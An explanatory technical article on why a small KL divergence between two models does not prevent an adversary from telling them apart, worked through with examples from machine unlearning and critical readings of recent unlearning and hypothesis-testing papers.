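# Why a small KL divergence between two models does not stop an adversary from telling them apart

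## What does it mean to tell two models apart, and what does a divergence bound measure?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Machine-learning researchers use it to compare models, and a small divergence between two models means, roughly, that they behave alike. It does not guarantee that nobody can tell which of the two models they are dealing with. Differential privacy, a standard for releasing results computed from personal data, gives another kind of bound, with two parameters ε and δ, and people often read it as such a guarantee.

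That reading matters in machine unlearning, where an engineer alters a trained model so that it looks as if it had never been trained on certain data. A company that has to erase a customer's records would like to show that nobody can tell the altered model from one trained without them. Whether a divergence bound shows this depends on which two distributions it compares and on what an adversary has access to.

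### The guessing game

Cryptographers define "telling apart" with a game. A challenger flips a fair coin to choose between two models, A and B. Without revealing the choice, she lets an adversary send the chosen model an input and read the answer. The adversary then guesses which model it was. *The Complexity of Distinguishing Distributions* (Baignères and Vaudenay, 2008) describes statistical hypothesis testing in much the same way, with a source that produces random samples and a distinguisher who gets a limited number of them.

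Suppose the adversary asks one yes-or-no question, to which A answers yes 60% of the time and B 50% of the time. He guesses A on a yes and B on a no. If the model is A, he guesses A 60% of the time (a true alarm), and if it is B, he guesses A 50% of the time (a false alarm). The difference, 0.1, is his *distinguishing advantage*. If the two models are equally likely, his chance of being right is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55, which is one half plus half the advantage. The advantage is 0 if he ignores the answer and 1 if he is never wrong.

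The best advantage any adversary can get from one answer is the *total variation distance* between the two models' answer distributions. Let P and Q be the distributions of A's and B's answers. Any deterministic rule amounts to a list S of answers on which the adversary guesses A, so its advantage is P(S) − Q(S). The total variation distance is defined as the largest value of this difference, which is reached when S contains every answer that A gives at least as often as B does. A randomised rule can't do better. *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* points out that such a rule becomes deterministic once its random choices are fixed, so its advantage is an average over deterministic rules and cannot exceed the best of them.

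"Any adversary" here includes one with unlimited computing power. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) treats this case separately from that of an efficient distinguisher, whose advantage may be smaller than the total variation distance because finding the best list S can be computationally hard.

### KL divergence, ε and δ

The KL divergence compares the same two distributions by their ratios. For each possible answer x, take the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), and average over the answers that A gives:

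KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the two models above, the sum is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), about 0.020 nats. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a true distance, because swapping the models changes its value. The change is slight in this example, but it can be much larger. If model A says yes once in a hundred times and model B never does, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.01 nats, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because a single yes rules out B and the ratio for that answer divides by zero. The best advantage from one query is 0.01 in either direction. A KL figure therefore needs its direction stated. It also does not measure the advantage directly, since a small value limits the advantage but a large value does not guarantee an appreciable one.

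An (ε, δ) bound replaces the average with a worst case. Two distributions are *(ε, δ)-indistinguishable* if, for every event S,

P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ and Q(S) ≤ e^ε P(S) + δ.

In the 60/50 example, the largest ratio is for the answer no, which B gives 50% of the time and A gives 40% of the time. The ratio is 1.25, so with δ = 0 the smallest possible ε is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. A positive δ allows a smaller ε. An ε of 0.1 requires a δ of about 0.058, and an ε of 0 requires a δ of 0.1, which is the total variation distance. For the model with the rare yes, no finite ε is enough when δ = 0, but a δ of 0.01 allows ε to be 0.

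| Chance of a yes from A and from B | Total variation | KL(P‖Q), nats | KL(Q‖P), nats | Smallest ε when δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.0201 | 0.0204 | 0.22 |
| 55% and 50% | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.11 |
| 1% and 0% | 0.01 | infinite | 0.0101 | none |

The *data-processing inequality* rules out any gain from running an elaborate analysis on the answer instead of just reading it. No computation on an observation, whether deterministic or random, increases the divergence between the two distributions from which the observation might have come. This holds for KL divergence, total variation and (ε, δ) bounds. Suppose a faulty line flips each answer with probability ¼ before it reaches the adversary. A's apparent rate of yes drops from 60% to 55% while B's stays at 50%, and every measure falls from the top row of the table to the middle one. *Lecture 11*, a set of notes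 on learning and testing probability distributions, gives the version for total variation. The inequality is easy to see when the processing is deterministic, because any event about the processed answer is also an event about the raw answer, so the adversary gets no list S that he did not already have.

The inequality applies only to computation on what the adversary has already observed. A second query, or any other related information the adversary obtains, is a new observation.

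### Training runs and answers

So far, P and Q have been distributions over the answers of two given models. People also use "the divergence between two models" to mean the divergence between a different pair of distributions, and the two divergences can differ enormously.

A neural network's starting weights are random, and the order of the training data usually is too, so two runs on the same data yield different models. A training procedure and a dataset therefore define a probability distribution over models. The *training-level* divergence is the divergence between two such distributions. It matters when someone receives a single model, perhaps with all its weights, and has to say which procedure produced it.

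The *answer-level* divergence, by contrast, is relevant when someone has to say which of two particular models, with their weights already fixed, is inside a box. It has a separate value for each input. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) computes a quantity of this kind, called KLDScore, by feeding a set of noisy images to two fixed models and adding up the KL divergences between their answers.

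Either divergence can be zero or nearly zero while the other is as large as possible. For example, a training procedure might produce, depending on the random seed, a model that always labels a certain blurry photograph "cat" or one that always labels it "dog", each with probability one half. Two runs of this procedure draw models from the same distribution, so the training-level divergence is zero. But if one run produces the "cat" model and the other the "dog" model, the answer-level divergence on that photograph is infinite, and an adversary who knows which model gives which label can tell them apart with one query.

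For the reverse case, *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each training example has its own weight. Training without the example leaves that weight at zero, so a removal method that leaves it small but non-zero reveals that the example was used. If the leftover weight is 0.001 and feeds a yes-or-no classifier through the logistic function, the chance of a yes moves from 0.5 to 0.50025, and the answer-level divergence is about a ten-millionth of a nat. Someone who can read the weights can still always tell the two models apart, because one has 0.001 where the other has 0. Since training in this example involves no randomness, the two distributions over models do not overlap, and the training-level divergence is infinite.

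Much of the disagreement over what a divergence bound is worth turns on which of these two quantities it limits.

### Machine unlearning

Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note that deleting the raw records from a database achieves little when a model trained on them still carries their traces. Unlearning is the attempt to remove those traces from the model. The *original model* (M_o) is trained on all the data. The data to be erased is the *forget set*, and the rest is the *retained set*. The *retrained model* (M_c, with c for "control") is trained from scratch on the retained set alone. The *unlearned model* (M_u) is the original model after it has been altered to resemble a retrained one.

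Retraining is the obvious remedy, but for a large model it takes a lot of time and computation. *Exact* methods try to get the same result with less computation. A common method is to save copies of the model during training. When a deletion request arrives, the engineer returns to a copy from before the forget set had any influence and resumes training without that set. Brimhall and colleagues observe that in the worst case this takes as much computation as starting over, for instance when a deleted record was in the first batch. For some models exact unlearning is trivial. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and looks up the most similar ones, so the engineer only has to delete the example from the store.

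*Approximate* methods skip the retraining and edit the weights directly. Some are *certified*, meaning that a proof bounds the gap between their output and that of retraining. The others are *heuristic* and have no such proof. "Bad teacher" unlearning, for example, trains the model to behave like a randomly initialised network on the forget set. Amnesiac unlearning keeps track of the training batches that contained forget-set examples and tries to undo their effect. Selective synaptic dampening scales down the weights that carry a lot of information about the forget set. The evidence for heuristic methods is typically a test score, such as the success rate of *membership inference*, an attack that tries to decide whether a given record was in the training data.

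### Why retraining became the standard

Experiments by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, show fairly plainly why the goal should be a model that resembles a retrained one, and not simply one that does badly on the deleted data. They trained small image classifiers on the faces of ten celebrities and then tried to remove 100 pictures of one of them. A network retrained without those pictures still recognised most of them, with an error rate of 15.3%, presumably because it was trained on other pictures of the same person. When they instead deleted the person's class from the output layer, the network got all 100 wrong, which made it conspicuously different from the retrained one. When they fine-tuned on random labels, the network's confidence on the forgotten images clustered around chance level, unlike that of a network never trained on them. Golatkar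 and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, because an attempt to hide something can draw attention to it.

Their definition of forgetting accordingly compares distributions. Let w be the weights of the original model, S a "scrubbing" function that edits them, and f a "readout function", meaning anything an attacker might compute from the edited weights. Scrubbing is optimal for f if there is some other function S₀, which makes no use of the forget set, such that

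KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

where D is the full training set and D_r the retained set. On the left one trains on everything, scrubs and reads out. On the right one trains on the retained set only, applies S₀ and reads out. The restriction on S₀ matters. Without it, S could do nothing at all while S₀ threw its input away and trained afresh on the full data; the two sides would match, and the model would have forgotten nothing. Another cheat survives the restriction, which is to let both functions replace the weights with a constant. That removes the forget set along with everything else the network learned, so Golatkar and colleagues minimise the divergence jointly with the loss on the retained set.

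A defender does not know which f an attacker will choose. Lemma 1 of the paper deals with this by showing that, for every f,

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ).

This is the data-processing inequality with the weights as the observation. To prove it, we group the possible weight settings by the readout they yield. Each group contributes a single term to the left side, computed from the group's total probabilities, and a sum with one term per member to the right side. By the log-sum inequality, the single term is at most the sum, and adding over the groups gives the lemma.

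A bound on the weights thus limits every readout, whether the attacker queries the network, measures its confidence, times how quickly it relearns the deleted pictures, or even simulates all possible training runs. If the divergence is zero, the attacker can do no better than chance at deciding whether the forget set was in the training data. However, f takes only the scrubbed weights S(w) as input, not a copy of the original weights w.

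In practice, the bound was far from zero for deep networks. Less than 1 nat of information about the forget set remained in a small logistic regression problem, but for their main image network Golatkar and colleagues computed upper bounds from about 3,000 nats, for the 100 faces, to about 458,000 nats, for a whole class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They also prove that the expected divergence caps the information that a readout carries about any attribute of the forget set. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most ln 2 nats, about 0.69, so even a cap of 3,000 nats is too high to limit what an attacker could learn about such a question. The networks may have leaked far less than these upper bounds, which appear to be loose. Each bound also comes from a single random seed, although the theory requires an average over many.

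Guo and colleagues, also in 2019, put an ε in place of the KL divergence and called the result *certified removal*. Let A be the training algorithm and M the removal mechanism. Then for every set T of models, every dataset D and every record x in it,

e^−ε ≤ P( M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T ) / P( A(D without x) ∈ T ) ≤ e^ε.

A relaxed version adds a δ as above. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training and removal, so this is again a training-level bound, but it limits the worst ratio, whereas Golatkar and colleagues bounded an average. Retraining satisfies it with ε = 0. Doing nothing also satisfies it, for a suitable ε, if the training algorithm was differentially private, because the output of such an algorithm never depends much on any one record. Differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy a lot, but certified removal is possible without it, as the nearest-neighbour classifier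 shows. Guo and colleagues place their method between retraining and doing nothing. For linear models, it moves the weights most of the way to where retraining would have put them and relies on noise added during training to mask the remaining difference.

They concede that this is a very strong notion of removal, and that weaker ones may meet data owners' expectations in practice. Later work has loosened it in more than one way. For instance, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) requires the guarantee to hold only on a collection of datasets that includes the actual dataset with probability at least 1 − φ, for a small φ chosen in advance, rather than on every possible dataset.

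## How much advantage does a small KL divergence leave after one query, and after many?

The KL divergence between two models' answers sets an upper bound on the adversary's advantage that is low for one answer and rises as answers accumulate. Suppose model A answers yes to a question 57% of the time and model B 50% of the time. With P and Q again as the distributions of A's and B's answers, KL(P‖Q) is 0.0098 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.0099. The adversary's best guess at which model is answering is right 53.5% of the time after one answer, 76% after 100 answers, and 98.7% after 1,000.

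### Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber

The standard link between KL divergence and advantage is *Pinsker's inequality*:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

where TV is the total variation distance, the best advantage from one observation. For A and B the right side is 0.0701, and the true value is 0.07. According to Canonne (2022), Pinsker himself proved a weaker form, and Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently found the best possible constant.

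The adversary's best rule turns an answer into a guess, and by the data-processing inequality the guesses under A and B diverge no more than the answers do. A guess has only two values, so it is enough to prove Pinsker's inequality for yes-or-no distributions, a reduction that *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) also uses. Let the chance of guessing A be p under model A and q under model B. As q moves away from a fixed p, the KL divergence grows from zero at the rate |q − p| / (q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, this rate is at least four times the gap |q − p|, so the divergence is at least 2(p − q)². Solving for the gap gives Pinsker's inequality. When q is near one half, q(1 − q) is near ¼, so the bound is almost exact for A and B. For rare events, the bound can be many times too high.

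At 2 nats the right side reaches 1, and Pinsker's inequality no longer tells us anything. The *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality* always stays below 1:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)) )

Pinsker's bound is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber up to a KL divergence of 1.594 nats, and looser above that (*On f-Divergences*, 2018). *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) also lists a simpler version of Bretagnolle–Huber due to Tsybakov, 1 − ½e^(−KL), which is slightly weaker but nearly identical for large divergences. Total variation is symmetric in P and Q, so all these bounds also hold with KL(Q‖P), and we can use whichever direction is smaller.

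### Why the divergence adds up

If a model answers n questions independently, the probability of the whole list of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the list is then the sum of the n logarithms for the separate answers. KL divergence is the average of this log ratio under the first model, and averages add, so n answers with a divergence of K nats each have a total divergence of nK nats.

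The usual method is to add up the KL divergence over all the answers, then convert the total to an advantage. Total variation does not add in this way. Adding 0.07 for each of a hundred answers would give an advantage of 7, but an advantage cannot exceed 1. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) states both inequalities in this form, with nK in place of K. For A and B, the inequalities give the upper bounds below on the chance of a right guess, shown beside the chance that the best rule achieves.

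| Answers | Total KL, nats | Ceiling from Pinsker | Ceiling from Bretagnolle–Huber | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0098 | 53.5% | 54.9% | 53.5% |
| 10 | 0.098 | 61% | 65% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 85% | 90% | 76% |
| 300 | 2.9 | none | 98.7% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | none | 99.999% | 98.7% |

The best rule is to count the yeses and guess A if they make up more than about 53.5% of the answers. After n answers, the expected counts are 0.57n and 0.50n, so the threshold is about 0.035n from each. The count has a standard deviation of about 0.5√n, so the threshold is 0.07√n standard deviations from either expected count, which is 0.7 for 100 answers and 2.2 for 1,000. Using a normal approximation, these distances correspond to the 76% and 98.7% above.

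The same argument shows that the number of queries the adversary needs scales as one over the KL divergence, so halving the divergence doubles the number of queries. If the gap is a small d instead of 0.07, the distance to the line is d√n standard deviations. Near one half, the divergence K is about 2d², so this distance is about √(nK/2), and the adversary's chance of being right depends only on the product nK. The adversary is right 76% of the time after about 1/K answers, and 99% of the time after about 11/K.

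By Pinsker's inequality, the advantage after n queries stays at or below 0.1 (a right guess 55% of the time) if K is at most 0.02/n. For a service that an adversary can query a million times, that limit is 0.00000002 nats per answer, which is 500,000 times smaller than a KL of 0.01. It is roughly the KL divergence between a yes rate of 50% and one of 50.01%.

### One long answer counts as many

A language model writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token depends on the ones before it. The tokens are not independent, but the divergence still adds up, because of the *chain rule*:

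KL(P‖Q) = Σ over t of the average, over texts written by A, of KL( P(token t | earlier tokens) ‖ Q(token t | earlier tokens) )

As before, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the earlier ones.

At 0.001 nats a token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 1 nat, as much as 100 yes-or-no answers from A and B. If the difference is spread fairly evenly over the tokens, an adversary who can compute both models' probabilities for the text identifies the model correctly about 76% of the time after one answer and about 98.7% of the time after ten. A divergence of 0.004 nats a token rounds to 0.00 at two decimal places, yet it adds up to 4 nats over 1,000 tokens.

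The chain rule averages the per-token divergence over texts sampled from A. Measuring the divergence on a fixed collection of documents gives a different average, which may leave out passages where the two models' predictions diverge.

### Direction and rare outputs

A and B are a mild case because both models give both answers often. Suppose instead that an unlearned model still prints a deleted customer's phone number in one answer out of 1,000, and the retrained model never does. Let P now be the distribution of the unlearned model's answers and Q the distribution of the retrained model's. As with the rare yes in the previous section, KL(P‖Q) is infinite and KL(Q‖P) is tiny, here about 0.001 nats.

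An adversary who draws 5,000 answers from the unlearned model has a probability of 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%, of seeing the number at least once, which proves that the box holds the unlearned model. If the box holds the retrained model, he can never prove it, but he grows more confident with each answer that lacks the number. After 5,000 such answers, the odds are about 149 to 1 that the box holds the retrained model.

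A small KL(Q‖P) per answer still allows a large advantage over many answers. At 0.001 nats per answer, 5,000 answers add up to 5 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber then allows an advantage of up to 0.997. The 0.001 nats is an average over answers written by the other model, Q, so it does not describe the worst output of the unlearned model, P.

In practice, neural networks seldom give any output a probability of exactly zero. If the retrained model prints the number with a probability of one in a trillion, KL(P‖Q) falls from infinity to about 0.02 nats, but seeing the number once still favours the unlearned model by a billion to one. Even this stricter direction of the divergence can be small, because it multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, about 21, by the one-in-1,000 chance that the unlearned model prints the number.

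One remedy for the asymmetry is to compute the divergence in both directions. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, build statistical tests for whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. That question is symmetric but most of the divergences they use are not, so they suggest taking the average or the maximum of the two directions. They also find that different divergences detect different localised differences and that none is best in every case.

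The rule of one over the KL needs care with the phone number, where it gives about 1,000 queries in one direction and zero in the other. Statisticians get a more reliable count from the *Hellinger divergence*, the sum over all answers of (√P(x) − √Q(x))². *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states that the number of samples needed to bring the error below one in ten is within a constant factor of one over the Hellinger divergence. For the 57% and 50% models, the Hellinger divergence is 0.0049, and the adversary needs about 330 answers to be right 90% of the time. For the phone number, it is 0.001, and the adversary needs about 1,600. Both counts are about 1.6 divided by the Hellinger divergence.

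The Hellinger divergence is never larger than the KL divergence in either direction, so a small KL divergence K keeps two models hard to tell apart for on the order of 1/K queries. A large KL divergence doesn't necessarily make them easy to tell apart. If each model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that the other never gives, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, but an adversary still needs about a million queries.

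Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, extend the count to cases where the two kinds of error have different limits or the two hypotheses are not equally likely. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) notes that the Hellinger divergence is not enough to determine how many answers an adversary needs for a small advantage. For example, a yes-or-no question that one model answers yes 50% of the time and the other 52.2% has a KL of about 0.001, as the phone number does. One answer to that question is enough for an advantage of 0.02, while the phone number takes about 20 answers. But after 5,000 answers, the adversary is right 99.7% of the time with the phone number and about 94% with the question.

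### A query count for unlearning

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, turn a measured KL divergence into a number of queries. In an appendix they imagine a black box that holds either the retrained model or the unlearned one. An attacker sends it data and sees only the predicted labels. He wants both his error rates, mistaking the retrained model for the unlearned one and the reverse, to be at most α. His verdict is a computation on the answers, so by the data-processing inequality the total divergence of the answers has to be at least that of the verdicts. This gives

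N ≥ (1 − 2α) ln( (1 − α)/α ) / (mean KL per query),

with the divergence taken from the retrained model to the unlearned one. (The paper's final formula misplaces a bracket in the logarithm, but its numbers agree with this version.) For α = 1/1,000 the top of the fraction is 6.89, so the attacker needs at least 138 queries at a mean KL of 0.05 and at least 69 at 0.1.

An attacker may need more than these minimum numbers. If one model answers yes to a yes-or-no question about 66% of the time and the other 50%, the KL is 0.05, and the attacker needs roughly 370 answers to get both error rates down to one in a thousand.

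If the forget set has fewer examples than this minimum, the attacker cannot distinguish the two models with an error rate of one in a thousand, even if he has the whole set. Dine and Furon argue that he cannot distinguish them with forget-set data at all, which is too strong. For example, suppose the forget set has 50 images at 0.1 nats each, fewer than the minimum of 69. If the two models answer yes to each image with rates of 72% and 50%, he is right about 95% of the time.

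The paper's own measurements are less reassuring than the examples of 0.05 and 0.1. In one experiment, a classifier trained to sort small photographs into vehicles and animals had to unlearn the aeroplanes. The paper's method corrects the classifier's outputs using simple statistical models of the data. The version that came closest to retraining had a mean KL of 0.48 nats on the forget set and 0.062 on test images. For these values the formula gives minimums of 15 and 112 queries, and the forget set contains thousands of aeroplanes. Several rival methods did far worse. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the forget set wrong, reached 2,400 nats. The KL in this direction becomes huge when the unlearned model gives almost no probability to a label to which the retrained model gives high probability. It would barely increase if only the unlearned model produced some rare output.

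Even two models that Dine and Furon retrained independently had a KL divergence of about 0.010 nats on the forget set, which means at least 690 queries are needed to tell them apart. Neither model had seen the aeroplanes in that set, so part of any such difference in answers is unrelated to the deleted data.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent random draws from the model's probabilities. A classifier that returns only its most probable label gives the same answer every time for a given image. Repeating a query then tells the attacker nothing new, but a single image that the two models label differently is enough to tell them apart, if he knows both labels. The retrained model classified 59.1% of the forgotten aeroplanes correctly and the unlearned one 61.9%, so their labels differ on at least 2.8% of these images. A chatbot that remembers the conversation also breaks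 independence, but the chain rule covers that case as long as the average is taken over the conversations that actually take place.

Dine and Furon also assume that the queries come from a fixed set of inputs, and they average the KL over that set. A mean of 0.1 nats over 1,000 images could come from 0.1 nats on every image, or from 10 nats on ten images and zero on the other 990. In the second case, 69 random queries miss all of those ten images about half the time, while an attacker who knows which images to pick may need only one query. Dine and Furon acknowledge that a handful of forgotten examples may remain perfectly identifiable, and they say that the calculation is not a privacy audit.

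The calculation does not include the original model. Dine and Furon concede that an attacker with the original and unlearned models, the full training data and the unlearning procedure could in principle find the forget set by exhaustive search, because their method involves almost no randomness.

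## What if the adversary picks the inputs, sees probabilities or holds the weights?

A KL divergence measured on test data is an average over the test inputs, so it limits only an adversary who draws inputs in the same way and sees one answer to each. It does not limit an adversary who chooses the inputs, reads the model's probabilities or has its weights.

### Chosen inputs

Suppose models A and B behave identically except on one input in a million. On that input, A outputs "yes" with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. The KL divergence there is 0.98 ln 99, or about 4.5 nats, so the average over all inputs is about 4.5 millionths of a nat. An adversary who sends random inputs needs about 1.7 million queries to identify the model correctly 90% of the time, because he has to hit that input by chance. If he knows which input it is, he can send it once and be right 99% of the time.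 If he sends it three times and takes the majority answer, he is right 99.97% of the time.

An engineer who measures the divergence would probably miss this. A random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of containing the input on which the models differ, and if it doesn't, the measured divergence is exactly zero.

To limit how well an adversary who picks the inputs can tell the models apart, we need the largest KL divergence on any input instead of the mean. By the chain rule, the total KL divergence after n queries is at most n times that maximum, even if he chooses each input based on earlier answers. The maximum is impractical to compute for a large network, and searching for the worst input gives only a lower bound on it.

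An adversary with copies of both models can search for inputs on which they disagree by following the gradient. This should work against almost any two networks, including two from separate retraining runs on the same data, so he learns little about deletion from finding such inputs. To learn whether the model he is testing was ever trained on the forget set, he needs inputs on which unlearned models differ consistently from retrained ones. The forget set and slightly altered copies of it are obvious places to look.

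In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) add small perturbations to a forget-set image and count how often the unlearned and retrained models each still give the right label. The *residual knowledge* around that image is the unlearned model's rate divided by the retrained model's rate. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model labels altered copies of the image correctly more often than the retrained model, which was not trained on the image.

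Altered copies also help the adversary when a classifier returns only its most probable label, because each noisy copy is a new input. If the unlearned model classifies 30% of the copies correctly and the retrained model 20%, an adversary who knows these rates identifies the model correctly about 88% of the time after 100 copies.

The paper also argues that an (ε, δ) certificate does not rule this out. Its Proposition 1 is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a particular model gets them wrong. An adversarial example is computed from the model, so by the data-processing inequality a bound on the distributions of models carries over to the distributions of adversarial examples. Hsu and colleagues accept this, but then consider the single model that a run has produced. According to the proposition, with probability 2δ/(1 − e^−ε) an adversarial example found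 against that model is at least e^(2ε) times as likely under one procedure as under the other, whereas the certificate has a factor of e^ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the factor rises from 2.7 to 7.4, with a probability of about 3 in 100,000.

The proof considers the set Z of models that are more than e^(2ε) times as likely to come out of unlearning as out of retraining. Let P_u and P_c be the probabilities under unlearning and retraining. The certificate gives P_u(Z) ≤ e^ε P_c(Z) + δ, and by the choice of Z, P_u(Z) > e^(2ε) P_c(Z). Together these give

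P_c(Z) < δ / (e^(2ε) − e^ε),

and similar steps cover the remaining cases. All the results are upper limits, so the argument shows that such a model turns up with probability *at most* 2δ/(1 − e^−ε). It may never turn up. Exact retraining, for example, satisfies the definition for every ε and δ, and its ratio is always 1. The larger factor also can't hold for every set of adversarial examples, as the proposition claims, because the set of all inputs has probability one under both procedures. The proof does establish that a certificate leaves room for rare models whose origin is easier to recognise. It does not establish that adversarial examples will expose a certified model.

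In Proposition 2, Hsu and colleagues claim that disagreement is inevitable in high dimensions, because almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to any given region that covers half the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, at least 84% of a unit sphere lies within 0.03 of such a region. So if two models disagree on half of all inputs, most inputs have a close neighbour on which they disagree. Disagreement on half of all inputs is a strong assumption for two models that are supposed to be nearly indistinguishable, although Hsu and colleagues consider it easy to satisfy when there are more than two classes. For the probability of this result, they again use the upper bound from Proposition 1 as if it were a lower bound.

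The experiments are better evidence. Hsu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a small five-class subset of it, and 100 classes of the larger photograph collection ImageNet. Each time, they then unlearned half the images of one class. On CIFAR-10, over 7% of the forget-set images showed residual knowledge at a perturbation of about 0.03, or 8 steps on the usual 255-level brightness scale. On the small subset, the ratio stayed above 1 for a method that treats the network as linear near its current weights, even though that method came within 3.2 percentage points of retraining, averaged over four standard scores. Only the paper's own method came closer to retraining.

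The ratio depends on how the copies are made. On the small subset, most methods had ratios above 1 with random noise, but several of these had ratios near 1 with a stronger search for perturbations. The experiments also don't show how far the ratio strays from 1 by chance, because Hsu and colleagues compare the retrained model with itself, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. They could have compared two separately retrained models instead.

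Hsu and colleagues propose an unlearning method that fine-tunes the original model to stay accurate on the retained set and to misclassify both the forget-set images and perturbed copies of them. This keeps the ratio near 1 for very small perturbations and pushes it below 1 for larger ones. They regard a ratio below 1 as more tolerable, and it is for someone who worries that a payment system still recognises her face. But an adversary who only wants to tell the models apart can use a ratio on either side of 1. They acknowledge the trade-off that training against larger perturbations can raise the certificate's ε. They also point out that a developer normally has no retrained model to use as a target, so he can lower the ratio but can't tune it to 1.

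### Visible probabilities

Many interfaces return a model's probabilities as well as its answer. When the answer is a random draw from those probabilities, the probabilities reveal at least as much as the answer, by the data-processing inequality, and usually far more. Take the two models from the previous section that say yes 57% and 50% of the time. An adversary who sees only sampled answers needs about 1,000 of them to be right 98.7% of the time. If the interface prints 0.57 or 0.50, and he knows which number belongs to which model, he needs one query. If it prints four decimals, one query is also enough for yes rates of 50% and 50.01%, which are hard to tell apart even after a million sampled answers. Rounding to two decimals would hide that gap, but not the one between 0.57 and 0.50.

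A model's output probabilities for a given input are fixed, so an adversary who can read them sees the same numbers every time. The KL divergence between what two models show this adversary is therefore zero if their probabilities match and infinite if they don't. When researchers report a KL divergence between two models' probabilities, it applies to an adversary who sees only outputs sampled from those probabilities.

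Usually the adversary does not have copies of both candidate models. He knows how retraining and unlearning work, and may have tried both himself, but he has not seen the training run that produced the model he is testing. With another random seed, the retrained model might have given a probability of 0.46 or 0.55 instead of 0.50. Seeing the probabilities removes the sampling noise, but he still can't be certain whether the model was retrained or unlearned, because the probabilities vary between training runs.

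Suppose that for some forget-set image, retrained models output 0.50 on average and unlearned models output 0.57, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, an adversary who sees one output correctly identifies which kind of model produced it 96% of the time. His accuracy falls to 76% if the standard deviation is 0.05, and to 57% if it is 0.2.

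More queries reliably reduce sampling noise, but they may do little against this kind. The same image gives the same number every time, and other images help only to the extent that their deviations are independent. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a hundred images with the same gap and independent deviations would take the adversary from 57% to 96%. But a run that scores high on one image may tend to score high on the others too. If the deviations on any two images have a correlation of 0.1, he cannot get above 71%, however many images he uses.

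For this adversary, the relevant divergence is the training-level one, between two distributions over models. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, accordingly define the reference for unlearning as the whole distribution of retrained models. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, compare sets of 20 runs because the features a network learns in one run may not recur in the next.

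In CIFAR-10 experiments by Hsu and colleagues, a membership-inference attack that used the probability of the correct label separated unlearned models from retrained ones much more clearly than error rates did. Retrained models mislabelled 9.5% of the forget set, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Models unlearned by noisy gradient descent, which fine-tunes on the retained set with added noise, mislabelled 10.7%, a difference of two standard deviations. The attack classified 22.5% of the forget-set images as unseen for the retrained models, again with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and 3.7% for the unlearned ones, a difference of about 30 standard deviations. Each standard deviation comes from only three runs, however. To run this attack, an adversary needs the forget set, as well as retained images and test images to train the attack on.

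### Access to the weights

A bound on a network's weights also applies to its outputs, but the reverse is not true, as the earlier example of a leftover weight of 0.001 showed.

An adversary rarely knows what value a particular weight should have, but he can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) and watch how it changes. Two models with the same outputs can respond differently to this training. Suppose each model computes an internal feature of its input and multiplies it by a final weight w to get its output. If w is 0 in both, both output 0 for every input. Now suppose that for some image the feature is 5 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. One step of gradient descent on that image changes w in proportion to the feature. Since the output is w times the feature, it changes in proportion to the feature squared, and the first model's output moves 2,500 times as far as the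 second's.

Dolgova and colleagues prove the general version, for networks in which one trains only the last layer. A step on example i changes the output on example j in proportion to the inner product of the two examples' features. Two models that agree on a set of inputs therefore continue to agree after every such step only if all these inner products match. Let Φ be the matrix with one row of features per example, and let gap_i be the difference between the two models' outputs on the whole set after a step on example i. Then

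Σ over i of ‖gap_i‖² / (η² ‖g_i‖²) = ‖Φ_c Φ_cᵀ − Φ_u Φ_uᵀ‖²

where η is the step size, g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and c and u stand for the retrained and unlearned models. The g_i must not be zero, because an example that the model already fits perfectly would teach it nothing.

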